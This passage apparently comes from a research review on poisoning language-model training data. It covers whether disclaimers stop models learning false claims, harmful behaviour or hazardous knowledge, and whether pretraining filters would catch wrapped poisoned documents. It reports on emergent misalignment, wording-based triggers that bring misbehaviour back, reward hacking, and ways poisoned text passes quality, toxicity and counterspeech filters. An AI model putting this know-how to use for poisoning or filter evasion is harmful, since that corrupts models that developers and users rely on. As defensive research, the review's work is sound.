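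One study seems to contradict the belief experiments. Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Rendering Data Unlearnable by Exploiting LLM Alignment Mechanisms*, wanted to help people stop others from training models on their text. They put a random legal-style sentence about safety, risk or liability in front of each training question, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on the questions and their correct answers. They then tested it on four sets of ordinary questions. A second model judged these percentages of answers correct:

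| Question set | Trained without disclaimers | Trained with disclaimers |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.4 | 38.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 61.0 | 41.5 |
| FreshQA | 39.7 | 4.0 |
| SimpleQuestions | 55.3 | 26.5 |

Paraphrasing the training text first made almost no difference. Neither did training all of the model's parameters instead of a small adapter.

Zhang and Sun argue that the disclaimers activate parts of the model that safety training has shaped, and that fine-tuning then makes the model use those parts even for harmless questions. They found layers that had little influence on answers after normal fine-tuning but did influence them after fine-tuning with disclaimers. When they moved these layers from the disclaimer-trained model into the normally trained one, it failed at the task too.

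Another possible explanation is that the model learned the answers but associated them with the legal sentences. Putting such a sentence before each test question would help check this, but the study doesn't report doing so. It also doesn't report the model's score before fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether the disclaimers prevented learning or damaged abilities the model already had, though a score of 4% on FreshQA looks more like damage.

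Either way, the study doesn't conflict with the belief results. The added sentences didn't indicate whether the answers were true, and the answers in the training data were correct, so a model that gets more questions wrong after this training hasn't rejected a claim because of its label. The study's example of an added sentence introduces a list of ways to cause acid rain, which isn't a disclaimer in the ordinary sense. In the most similar belief experiment, Slocum and colleagues put a notice of falsehood in the user's question, and it did not weaken belief in plausible claims.

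This probably involves a different mechanism, with limited relevance to a web poisoner. Zhang and Sun expect the method to work less well on models with little safety training, and a model in pretraining has usually had none. The mechanism could matter more to someone who poisons a fine-tuning dataset, because an alarming legal notice might keep the model from learning the poisoner's lesson along with everything else.

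### Four rival explanations

The loss argument explains why a model can ignore a disclaimer, but not why it usually does. There are at least four possible explanations, none of which has been tested directly with wrapped documents.

The disclaimer's small share of the document's tokens is the simplest explanation, but it can't be the whole one. Longer disclaimers did little better than short ones on plausible claims, while an instruction to pretend worked even though most of the training text still presented the story as true. The legal sentences in the study by Zhang and Sun had a large effect although, in the kind of fine-tuning they describe, only the answers count towards the loss. A label's length seems to matter less than what the label leads the model to do with the text. But nobody seems to have changed a disclaimer's weight in the loss while keeping its wording the same.

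A second possibility is that models have too little practice with such labels. They would need to see that claims under a disclaimer turn out false elsewhere in the data, as with the unreliable tag. This explanation has the best support, but the evidence comes from random strings and aliases. An obvious objection is that pretraining data already contains many fact-checks and corrections. These may be too inconsistent to teach the pattern, since web pages use many different labels and often repeat a false claim without one.

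The data in these experiments is also unusually narrow and repetitive. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on one subject shift towards it even when they process unrelated text. Removing this shift made the models worse at predicting their training documents. A model trained on thousands of documents about cakes, for example, predicts them better if it is always ready to talk about cakes. That readiness would help just as much whether the documents called their claims true or false.

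Minder and colleagues found that mixing in ordinary text reduced the shift. At a one-to-one ratio, which Slocum and colleagues used in their standard mix, an AI agent mostly failed to identify the subject of the training from the shift. The plausible beliefs survived disclaimers despite this mixing, which is evidence that narrow training isn't the whole explanation. But Minder and colleagues tested the mixing on much smaller models, and training on a one-to-one mix is still narrow. They warn against assuming that narrowly trained models behave like models with broader training.

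The last possible explanation is that small adapters may have room for the claim but not for the condition attached to it. Slocum and colleagues normally used adapters of rank 64, where the rank limits how complex a change the adapter can make. At the lowest rank, 1, the model learned false claims poorly after one pass through the documents but well after ten, so a belief needs little room. A condition might need more, but the rank-64 adapters learned to mention a claim mainly when a tag was present. This makes adapters the weakest of the four explanations, although nobody seems to have compared them with full fine-tuning on the same wrapped documents.

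### An experiment to separate them

To separate these explanations, researchers could train models on the same invented claims in plain and wrapped documents and measure the difference in belief. They would then repeat the comparison with one change at a time:

- count each disclaimer token several times in the loss, until the disclaimer carries as much weight as the body;
- first train the model on other claims with the same disclaimers, along with questions and answers that show the labelled claims to be false and the unlabelled ones true;
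- spread the documents thinly through a large, varied body of text;
- train all the parameters instead of an adapter.

If a change makes wrapped documents much less convincing than plain ones, that supports the explanation it was designed to test. The practice run needs a control with random first-stage labels, because training on many true and false claims could make a model more sceptical in general. The changes should also be tried together, because practice, for example, might only help when the data is varied. Researchers should question the model both with and without the disclaimer, to distinguish a model that never learned the claim from one that learned it but tied it to the disclaimer.

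The results for practice and variety would matter most for judging an attacker who can only publish on the web. Pretraining provides some of both, while a poisoned fine-tuning dataset may provide neither. If models learn to heed disclaimers from either one, the fine-tuning experiments overstate the effect of web documents wrapped in disclaimers.

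## Does a warning stop a model from learning harmful behaviour or hazardous knowledge?

A warning probably stops neither, but for different reasons. Hazardous knowledge is true, so a model can learn it along with the warning. Behaviour depends more on context, because a model can learn to misbehave everywhere or only where the prompt resembles its training text. Text that requests a behaviour can tie it to a context fairly well. Researchers have tested text that condemns a behaviour much less, and there are reasons to doubt that it works the same way.

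### Learning to do something and learning how

Most capable models can already write an insult or insecure code when asked. A poisoner who targets behaviour therefore only has to change what the model does when nobody asks. A warning label could interfere with that, since the model might learn to be insulting only on pages that carry one.

A poisoner who wants to teach a model hazardous knowledge needs it to give correct instructions that it couldn't give before. A danger notice doesn't contradict the instructions, so at most it will probably make the model less likely to share them, and a determined user may still be able to extract them.

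Harmful behaviour and hazardous knowledge also need different tests. Researchers can measure a behaviour by giving the model ordinary prompts and counting how often the behaviour appears. A model that refuses to answer a hazardous question may still have learned the answer, so a test of knowledge has to get past the refusal.

### Asking for the behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting is the best-studied way of using a label to stop a model from picking up a behaviour. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, describe it for a developer whose fine-tuning data teaches something useful along with something unwanted:

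1. Start with prompts and answers that show the unwanted behaviour, such as code that passes the one visible test by hard-coding the expected result.
2. Add an instruction to each prompt that asks for this behaviour, such as a request for code that works only on the test case provided. Leave the answers as they are.
3. Fine-tune the model on the changed prompts and the original answers.
4. Use the finished model with ordinary prompts that don't contain the instruction.

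The researchers tried this in four settings:

| What the answers taught | Model | Effect of asking for it during training |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding to pass a visible test | Qwen2 7B | Less hard-coding and more correct solutions |
| Rating restaurant reviews higher if they mention ambiance | Llama 3 8B Instruct | The best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Agreeing with a user's answer to a maths problem | Gemma 2B Instruct | Most instructions that treated the user as correct reduced agreement with wrong answers |
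| Rude but persuasive replies to Reddit posts | Qwen2 7B | Four of five instructions made the replies less hostile |

The content of the instruction mattered. In the coding experiment, Wichers and colleagues also tried four unrelated instructions, such as not to write any code in C#, and these did much worse than instructions to hard-code. Unrelated instructions also did poorly in the maths experiment. Telling the model to praise the user, a related instruction, made the finished model praise users less but did not stop it from agreeing with their wrong answers. Small changes in wording also had large effects. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

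They also tested instructions against the unwanted behaviour, but only after training. They fine-tuned the model normally, then added a safety instruction to the test prompts, such as a request for a general solution to the coding problem. Every inoculation prompt in the coding experiment worked better than this, and in the maths experiment the best safety instruction reduced agreement with wrong answers only slightly. So a plain prohibition at test time did little to correct behaviour the model had already learned. The experiments didn't test prohibitions in the training data, where a poisoner's disclaimer would be.

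### Why condemning it may not work

Wichers and colleagues sketch a mathematical model of inoculation that does make a prediction about prohibitions. It concerns how far training changes a behaviour when the researchers later test the model without the instruction:

change = *k* × (level that training rewards − level the instruction already produces)

The first level is how much of the behaviour the model would show if it matched the training answers perfectly. The second is how much the model shows before this training when given the instruction. The factor *k* is the share of the training effect that carries over to prompts without the instruction. In a test with eight traits, such as brevity and empathy, *k* was usually close to 1.

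Suppose, with invented figures, that every training answer is hard-coded, that the untrained model hard-codes 10% of the time without any instruction, and that *k* is 0.9. If an instruction to hard-code raises the untrained model's rate to 80%, training can add only 20 percentage points, and the finished model hard-codes 28% of the time without the instruction. If a warning instead lowers the untrained model's rate to 5%, the training answers are more surprising to the model, so it has more to learn from them. Training can then add 95 points, and the finished model hard-codes about 96% of the time without the warning.

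The same study has a little evidence for this. In small experiments on traits like playfulness, some instructions made the model show less of a trait before training. Training with those instructions left the model with more of that trait than ordinary training did. The researchers call this negative inoculation. But none of those instructions was a warning about harm.

The theory is also incomplete. It predicts that the more strongly an inoculation prompt produces the behaviour before training, the better it will work, and in four of the five cases tested the correlation was 0.57 or higher. But in the coding experiment with Qwen2 7B, the prompts worked even though none of them made the model hard-code before training. The researchers think this model had too little practice at following instructions. A prompt can therefore help without first producing the behaviour, perhaps because it names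 the behaviour and gives the model something to associate it with. A warning also names the behaviour, so it might give some protection too. To find out, researchers would have to compare models fine-tuned on the same bad answers with a request, with a prohibition and with no label, which none of these studies did.

### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

Even when inoculation prompting seems to work, it can leave the behaviour in the model. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which narrow training, such as on insecure code, leads a model to misbehave on unrelated subjects. Inoculation prompting mostly removed this misbehaviour on ordinary test questions, but it returned when the test prompts resembled the training prompts, including some test prompts that meant the opposite.

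The clearest example of an opposite prompt comes from an experiment with GPT-4.1. The researchers mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction. Without inoculation, a model trained on this mix called itself Hitler 31% of the time when the prompt included that instruction.

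The researchers then trained ten models with a system prompt that told them to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without a system prompt at test time, seven of the ten called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of answers. With the training prompt restored, the rate was close to 100% in the nine models where inoculation had worked. The rate was also substantial when the prompt instead said "Never adopt any unexpected characters" or told the model to be funny while role-playing.

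These results varied a lot. Under the prompt about being funny, some models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time. A different inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known person from the twentieth century might, left a much narrower trigger, which only very similar prompts set off. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When it was trained on its own wrong answers rather than another model's, the opposite prompt no longer caused misalignment, but the exact training prompt still did in 11.6% of answers.

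All of these models had trained on prompts that requested or permitted the behaviour, so the experiments don't show what a model learns from a prohibition. But they suggest that a model can associate a behaviour with a prompt's wording more than with its meaning. If the same happens with wrapped documents, a disclaimer could keep bad behaviour out of most conversations but trigger it when a prompt uses similar wording. Developers often put rules against harmful advice in system prompts, and those rules could resemble the disclaimer.

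A statement of good intentions can have this effect too. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but gave them 7.1% of the time when the researchers added similar language about preparing a class to the questions. A model trained on secure code stayed near zero in both tests. GPT-4o showed hardly any effect, at 0.3%.

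### Documents about an AI that misbehaves

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that most resembles a wrapped document with a harmful example. They generated documents about AI systems that behave badly in a special mode and normally everywhere else. In a typical document, an assistant plays down the symptoms of a possible heart attack. A researcher then explains in a note that the answer is harmful, that the special mode caused it, and that the assistant would otherwise have told the user to get emergency help.

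The mode's name was a new token with no earlier meaning. The researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter base model from Nvidia on 300 million tokens of these documents and an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text, then gave it ordinary chat training. After that, the model gave no risky advice in their tests and showed broader misalignment only 2% of the time, although its training documents contained many examples of an AI giving such advice.

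This result is encouraging because it shows that training on many harmful examples with disclaimers doesn't necessarily make the finished assistant misbehave. It doesn't show that the notes protected the model, though. The researchers didn't train a model on the same transcripts without the notes, and the chat training may have removed whatever the documents taught. The test prompts also left out the special token.

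The documents had a different purpose, which was to protect the model from later bad training. The researchers next fine-tuned it on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, with system prompts that placed it in the special mode. They then tested it without the token:

| Test prompt | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| No mode mentioned | 21% | 17% |
| "Sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
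| "Simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| "Quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

A model with the same fine-tuning and system prompts, but no exposure to the documents, gave risky advice 49% of the time and showed broader misalignment 41% of the time. The documents more than halved both rates, except when a prompt used an ordinary English word close to the mode's name. Standard inoculation prompting reduced risky advice more and broader misalignment by about the same amount.

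Telling a model that it was *not* in the special mode didn't reliably stop the misbehaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with three trained models in a version of the experiment with reinforcement learning. One misbehaved on both sets of test questions, one still gave risky advice but was less misaligned otherwise, and one improved on both, but none avoided misbehaviour completely.

Some of the protection came simply from having a distinctive context. Documents in which the special mode made the AI talk constantly about baking also reduced misalignment after the harmful fine-tuning, though less than documents about unsafe behaviour did. With reinforcement learning, documents on harmless topics like this failed to protect the model. More documents didn't always help. The model gave risky advice least often after 300 million tokens, at 26%, and more often after 1.8 billion, at 38%. The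 researchers suggest that past a certain point the examples of misbehaviour may outweigh the statements that confine it to the special mode, but they didn't test this. The method also failed on a 30-billion-parameter model and had mixed results on a 550-billion-parameter one.

Jose and Stastny's documents defending reward hacking didn't keep the model from becoming broadly misaligned when it later learned to reward hack. Those documents defended the behaviour in general, as a way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests, while O'Brien and colleagues' documents confined it to a mode that the researchers could name during the later training. The two studies differ in too many other ways to compare approval with disapproval. A direct comparison would need the same transcripts with a note praising the behaviour in one version and condemning it in the other.

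### Keeping a behaviour attached to its label

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tied the behaviour more tightly to its label, but their method needed much more preparation. They first taught an otherwise frozen model a new token for the unwanted trait, using about a thousand pairs of answers to the same request, one with the trait and one without. They then fine-tuned the model on a dataset that was half bad answers and half clean examples. The bad answers had the token as their whole system prompt, and some of the clean examples had prompts that negated the label. Finally, they removed the token so that users couldn't enter it.

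They compared the new token with an English label that also had clean examples alongside it. On tasks such as reckless sports advice, models trained with the English label gave misaligned answers 12 to 32% of the time when the label was typed back in. Models trained with the new token gave misaligned answers to prompts with the English label at most 8% of the time. For one model trained on sports advice, the rate fell from 32% to 0.1%.

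However, the behaviour was still in the model. Africa and Holmes used the models' weights to search for prompts that would bring it back, and recovered much of it in two of the three models. The method also failed for two other traits, agreeing with wrong answers and writing hostile replies.

A disclaimer on a web page has none of these advantages. It uses ordinary words that anyone can type, and no one has trained the model beforehand to connect those words with the behaviour. The poisoner also has no reason to supply clean examples that show the model where the behaviour stops.

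### Marking hazardous knowledge

The most relevant study on hazardous knowledge is *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026), which aimed to keep the knowledge in the model. Its two-stage method is meant to make models refuse dangerous biology questions without also refusing related harmless ones.

In the first, they continued pretraining on a collection of biology texts and put a special token before each hazardous sentence. To find these sentences, they turned each sentence into a vector of numbers and measured how closely it pointed in a "hazardous" direction derived from two sets of keywords. This method marked 40.5% of the collection. The token was part of the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict it.

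In the second, they fine-tuned the model on 2,000 hazardous questions, each with two answers. The model learned to give the hazardous information when the special token came just before the answer, and to refuse when the token was absent. The fine-tuning data also included ordinary material to preserve the model's other abilities.

For Qwen2.5 14B, the results on multiple-choice questions were:

| Model | Hazardous biology, correct | General and neighbouring subjects, correct |
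|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Marked text, with both answers | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| Refusals only | 1.9% | 47.9% |

The low score on hazardous questions mostly reflects refusals, so it doesn't show that the model forgot the material. The model trained on marked text refused 87.9% of open-ended hazardous questions. Judges found usable hazardous detail in 6.9% of its answers, compared with 45.0% before training. It also refused 30.1% of questions about ordinary virology, less than the 48.2% for the model trained only to refuse.

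Lee and colleagues then varied how many of the hazardous answers in the fine-tuning data were correct, from 30% to 100%. Models that showed more hazardous knowledge when tested with the token present were better at refusing only the dangerous questions (correlation 0.54). A model can evidently learn a label and still retain detailed knowledge of the material it covers.

A danger notice in poisoned text therefore probably wouldn't stop a model from learning hazardous knowledge, though the study didn't test ordinary notices. The refusals came from explicit training on what to refuse, which a notice on a web page doesn't provide. That training held up when a user typed the special token into a question, but Lee and colleagues assume that attackers can't get the model's weights. Someone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it again or insert the token wherever they like.

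### When a false fact changes behaviour

False beliefs and harmful behaviour are different effects of data poisoning, but training a model on false claims can also make it behave harmfully. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found that training on harmless-looking false answers can make a model broadly misaligned, especially if the model doesn't believe the answers.

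They first fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, sorted within each subject into five levels from slightly wrong to absurd. They then asked the trained models unrelated questions designed to reveal misalignment. After training on the mildest mathematical errors, 4% of responses were misaligned, compared with over 60% after training on the most absurd ones. In all four subjects, the less credible the wrong answers were to the original model, the more misaligned it became after training. The trained models repeated the wrong answers in conversation but still gave the true ones a higher probability in multiple-choice tests.

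The second experiment was closer to an ordinary factual update. The researchers chose 12 facts that the model already believed, such as Britain's vote to leave the European Union, and created two sets of false answers about each. For the first set, called "instructed-false", they told a model to answer based on a false claim and never admit that it was false. For the second, "immersive-false", they described a consistent world in which the claim was true, including its consequences, and told the model that it knew the claim was true. The two sets had similar questions and answers of similar length. The researchers removed the instructions before fine-tuning, so the training data contained only the questions and answers.

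Both kinds of training made the model repeat the false claim, but the instructed-false answers caused more misalignment on both sets of test questions for 11 of the 12 facts. For the remaining fact, about mitochondria, they caused more on one set and tied on the other. Measurements with a truth probe showed that most models represented the false claim as true after immersive-false training. After instructed-false training, more of the original belief survived, and models that kept more of it tended to be more misaligned (the correlation was 0.96 on one question set and 0.77 on the other). Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that training a model to assert what it doesn't believe causes the misalignment. The probe results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the two kinds of answers also differed in wording.

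Neither dataset contained disclaimers, and the researchers removed answers that hinted that the claim was false. Even so, the result raises the possibility that wrapping documents in disclaimers makes a model's behaviour worse. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, disclaimers reduced belief in egregious claims. If a model believes a claim less but keeps repeating it, it could end up in the same conflicted state. This remains untested, because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained only on questions and answers, not on documents.

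They also checked whether content screens would have caught the more damaging dataset. For seven of the facts, they ran 400 answers from each version through Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, and through GPT-4o, which scored them for harm. These are the shares that each screen flagged:

| Training data | Llama Guard 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| False facts, highest share in any dataset | 2.25% | 1.25% |
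| Bad medical advice | 75.8% | 95.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| Good medical advice | 18.3% | 0% |
| Prudent financial advice | 48.8% | 0% |

Most of the false-fact datasets had no flagged answers, and neither screen could distinguish the two versions. Llama Guard seems to have flagged advice partly because of its subject, since it also flagged a good deal of sound advice. Even if a disclaimer prevented every flag on false facts like these, the share of text that passed could rise by only about 2%.

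A simple classifier that counted words separated the two versions with 89.3% accuracy, but this fell to 59.6%, close to chance, on a fact it hadn't seen. The researchers also tried persona vectors, which measure how strongly a text activates traits such as dishonesty inside a model. Both versions scored higher than true answers on dishonesty and manipulativeness, so the method responded to the falsehoods, but it didn't reliably identify the version that caused more misalignment. The instructed-false answers scored higher than the other version on both traits, and on sycophancy, for all seven facts. But only the difference in sycophancy was statistically clear for every fact, and it may just reflect the instruction to assert the claim without qualification.

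## What do filters check, and would a disclaimer change their decision?

Most filters on training data check a document's form, words or subject, and few check whether its claims are true. Adding a disclaimer would probably not change these filters' decisions. It could have much more effect on a filter that separates text promoting something harmful from text that discusses or rejects it, because a harmful document with a disclaimer resembles the text such a filter should keep. The evidence is indirect, since none of the studies below ran the same documents through a filter with and without a disclaimer.

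### From a web page to a quality score

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt four public pipelines: C4, FineWeb and DCLM-baseline for web text, and StarCoder2 for code. The steps differ between pipelines, but a web page goes through most of them in roughly this order.

Text extraction comes first, and extractors differ in what they keep as a page's main text. For example, FineWeb's extractor discards a long list of links as navigation, while C4's keeps it. An extractor could also wrongly discard a disclaimer as part of the page's layout. Later filters would then check only the body, and the model would train on it without the disclaimer.

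A small classifier then estimates what language the text is in, but it doesn't check whether the text makes sense. FineWeb's classifier rated one page of computer-generated nonsense about the Red Sox and the Dutch 98.5% likely to be English, and the page is in the released dataset.

Surface-quality rules measure features such as how often lines repeat and what share of the words contain a letter. C4's filters also remove pages that contain a word from a blocklist. A disclaimer adds a few ordinary sentences, which would barely change the measurements and can't remove a blocked word from the page.

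Duplicate removal compares the wording of documents and deletes near-copies. A disclaimer repeated word for word would make a poisoner's documents slightly more alike, so it could only make this step more likely to delete them.

Some pipelines then use a learned quality classifier, a small model that scores each document. The classifier used to build FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, rates how educational a page is. A page that corrects an error might seem more educational than one that only makes the error, so a disclaimer could slightly raise a page's score. But these classifiers already give some incorrect text high scores.

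### Fluent errors get through

The best evidence comes from Poison Fountain, the service that feeds faulty material to AI companies' crawlers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected 2,000 of its responses in August 2026, and three of them checked a sample of 322 by hand. They counted a document as defective if it used a programming function that doesn't exist, misused a real one, stated something false or contained broken logic. One program, for instance, wrote an empty value exactly when it had real data to write. They found that 66.5% of the code and 69.6% of the text was defective.

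StarCoder2's filters kept 93.6% of the service's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from the code-sharing site GitHub. They also didn't pick out the bad documents, since 65.2% of the checked code they kept was defective.

The results for text varied much more. C4's filters kept 50.8% of the service's text, FineWeb's kept 13.0% and DCLM-baseline's kept 0.1%. The filters removed text for reasons unrelated to its errors. Most of the service's text looked like technical documentation, and the rule about words containing letters accounted for 97.2% of the removals. FineWeb's filters kept even less real technical documentation, 0.3%.

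The learned classifiers did no better. The FineWeb-Edu classifier gave the poisoned text a slightly higher average score than ordinary FineWeb text (1.21 against 1.14). When the researchers applied DCLM-baseline's classifier directly, it rated 42.6% of the poisoned text as good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from a raw crawl.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also tested three published poisoning attacks that other researchers had shown to work on models. They ran each poisoned document and its clean original through the filters. The survival rates differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests the poisoned documents survived more often than the originals.

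None of this poisoned data carried a disclaimer. Most of it didn't need one, because a poisoner gains nothing by admitting that a claim is false if the filter never checks the claim.

Developers could add a check for truth, but it would be hard to get right. Six language models and a group of human annotators labelled the same 322 documents using the same definitions. Their agreement was measured with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The human annotators reached 0.92 among themselves, while the models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57. Three of the models estimated the overall share of defective documents about right, but flagged different documents. They were worst at spotting broken logic and misused functions, which requires reading the whole document.

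Even an accurate truth check could pass a wrapped document. The story of the Quillmere Bridge contains a false date, but the document correctly says that the bridge never existed, so a check on the whole document should approve it. A check on each sentence would reject it, but would also reject honest fact-checks.

### Filters that look for offensive text

Some pipelines also try to remove harmful content. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) divides the usual methods into blocking web addresses, blocking words and using classifiers. A disclaimer wouldn't affect the first two, because it doesn't change a page's address or remove its offensive words. Word lists can catch innocent text, such as a page that discusses a slur without insulting anyone.

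For years the best-known classifier was Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit. According to *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), it learned from forum comments that people had labelled for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity, and it scores each text from 0 to 1. It measures how offensive a text is, so a calm false claim may score low with or without a disclaimer.

The way developers apply a classifier to long pages also matters. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, tested Perspective on web pages by cutting each page into pieces of 500 characters and taking the worst score:

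page score = max(score of piece 1, score of piece 2, …)

The filter scores a page by its worst piece, so a polite disclaimer in a separate piece can't lower the score. If the filter averaged the pieces instead, every harmless sentence would dilute the offensive ones. Using the maximum is therefore a simple protection against disclaimers, though it can also flag a legitimate page for one offensive quotation. In this test, Perspective caught only 51% of the harmful pages.

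### A two-stage filter for hazardous biology

Filters for hazardous knowledge work differently, because dangerous instructions can be perfectly polite. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, built one to keep language models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They worked with published papers on related subjects as a safer stand-in for truly dangerous material. The filter has two stages:

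1. A program searches each document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from 15,231 papers on the hazardous subjects. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stay in the training data without further checks.
2. A classifier reads the remaining documents and estimates the probability that each one concerns the hazardous subjects. The filter removes those above a threshold.

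The word search cleared about 92% of pretraining documents, so only the rest went to the slower classifier. On a test set of scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, the search caught 98% of the hazardous documents, and 58% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. When the researchers added ordinary web pages to the test, it still caught 98%, but only 44% of its flags were correct. More than a third of the test documents were hazardous, and such documents are much rarer on the web, so a larger share of the flags there would be wrong.

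The classifier is meant to keep harmless documents that the word search flags. In a later training stage with more scientific text, the word search alone would have removed 9.36% of documents, and adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96%. Running both stages on all the training data took 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

The filter worked well for its purpose. A 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered data scored 25.7% on the harder version of a hazardous-biology test, about what it would get by guessing. A model trained on unfiltered data scored 36.3%. Filtering didn't lower the average score on general tests.

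But the filter also removed a lot of harmless text, including a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. These mistakes suggest that the filter responds to a document's subject and vocabulary rather than to what the author wants readers to do.

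This makes the filter hard to get past with a disclaimer. A danger notice doesn't remove any of the technical terms, so the document still goes to the classifier. The researchers set the classifier's threshold at about 1%, so the document would pass only if the notice led the classifier to rate it almost certainly harmless. They also trained the classifier on copies of the hazardous papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, all with the same label as the original. This should have taught it to disregard the form the knowledge takes, though they didn't test danger notices.

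The threshold could change this. With a threshold of 50%, the same two filter stages removed only 2.02% of documents in the later training stage. This setting keeps more legitimate biology text, but a disclaimer would also need to change a harmful document's score less to get it through.

A danger notice probably wouldn't help a poisoner much against a strict filter like this one. It's harder to say how well this applies to the largest companies. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues note that several mention filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but none says precisely what it removes or how.

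### Using words and mentioning them

A filter for hate or misinformation can't rely as easily on subject and vocabulary, because people who oppose a claim use much the same words as people who believe it. Philosophers distinguish between using a word, as in "The bridge fell down", and mentioning it, as in "'Bridge' has six letters". Similarly, someone who writes "the claim that the bridge fell down is false" mentions the claim without making it.

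Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether classifiers respect this distinction. They used pairs of texts, each consisting of a hateful or false statement and a reply that rebuts it, often by repeating some of its words. A good classifier should flag the statement and leave the rebuttal alone. These were some of the error rates:

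| Task and classifier | Rebuttals wrongly flagged | Harmful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Hate: Perspective (toxicity score) | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| Hate: GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| Hate: GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| Misinformation: a RoBERTa fake-news classifier | 97.9% | 5.1% |
| Misinformation: GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.1% | 13.9% |
| Misinformation: GPT-4 | 10.2% | 8.0% |

The RoBERTa classifier, a small model trained to detect fake news, flagged nearly everything, so in this test it could hardly tell a false claim from its correction. GPT-4 did much better, and its mistakes seem to come partly from confusing use (making a claim) with mention (quoting it). When the researchers asked it to classify each rebuttal as use or mention, it was wrong about a fifth of the time. It wrongly flagged 15.8% of the rebuttals it misclassified and 4.5% of those it classified correctly.

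The models also tended to flag rebuttals that contained terms from vaccine controversies, such as "mRNA". They made fewer mistakes when the writer rejected the claim strongly than when the disagreement was subtle. A disclaimer that openly calls its document false is therefore the kind of signal these models respond to.

The researchers then defined use and mention in GPT-4's prompt, gave examples and asked it to reason step by step. With this prompt, GPT-4 wrongly flagged only 1.6% of the rebuttals of hate and 4.2% of the rebuttals of misinformation. The share of harmful statements it caught also fell slightly, from 80.0% to 77.6% for hate and from 92.0% to 89.6% for misinformation.

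The fix clearly helps honest speakers, but a wrapped document could exploit it. Gligorić and colleagues warn that it might let harmful content spread in the form of counterspeech. If GPT-4 mistook a wrapped document for a rebuttal of misinformation, the fix would raise the document's chance of passing from about 90% to 96%. However, all the rebuttals in the test were sincere, so the results don't show how often a model would believe a poisoner's disclaimer.

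### What has changed since 2024

Newer models can handle simple cases well. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) presents 72 pairs of sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. In each pair, one sentence uses a slur against a woman and the other condemns the same slur. The best of five simple classifiers flagged none of the 72 condemnations but missed 14 of the insults. A frontier language model classified every sentence correctly, although the sentences were short and came from templates.

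Language models still struggle with harder moderation tests. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge texts by one criterion at a time. One criterion was offensive wording, another was the author's harmful intent, and a third was whether the text showed readers how to do something harmful. The models often flagged mild, joking or quoted language as offensive, but they missed many texts with harmful intent. Across four datasets, GPT-5.2 caught between 33% and 90% of the texts with harmful intent, and Gemini caught between 16% and 80%. The correct labels came from a formula applied to another model's ratings, which agreed substantially with human judgement on a sample, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

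The models also had trouble judging intent separately from instructions. When a text met only one of these two criteria, they often gave the same answer for both. This matters for hazardous know-how because a disclaimer can make an author seem well-meaning while leaving the instructions just as usable. A model that confuses the two criteria might therefore let the instructions through.

Explaining a distinction in the prompt doesn't always work, either. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, report that Perspective is being phased out and that platforms are turning to language models. They tested eight such models on 300 posts containing reclaimed slurs, which the targeted communities sometimes use among themselves with pride. No model's decisions reliably matched those of annotators from these communities. Adding definitions to the prompt changed the models' explanations more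 than their decisions. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the success of Gligorić and colleagues, because the meaning of a reclaimed slur depends heavily on who is speaking, while a rebuttal or disclaimer makes the writer's position explicit in the text.

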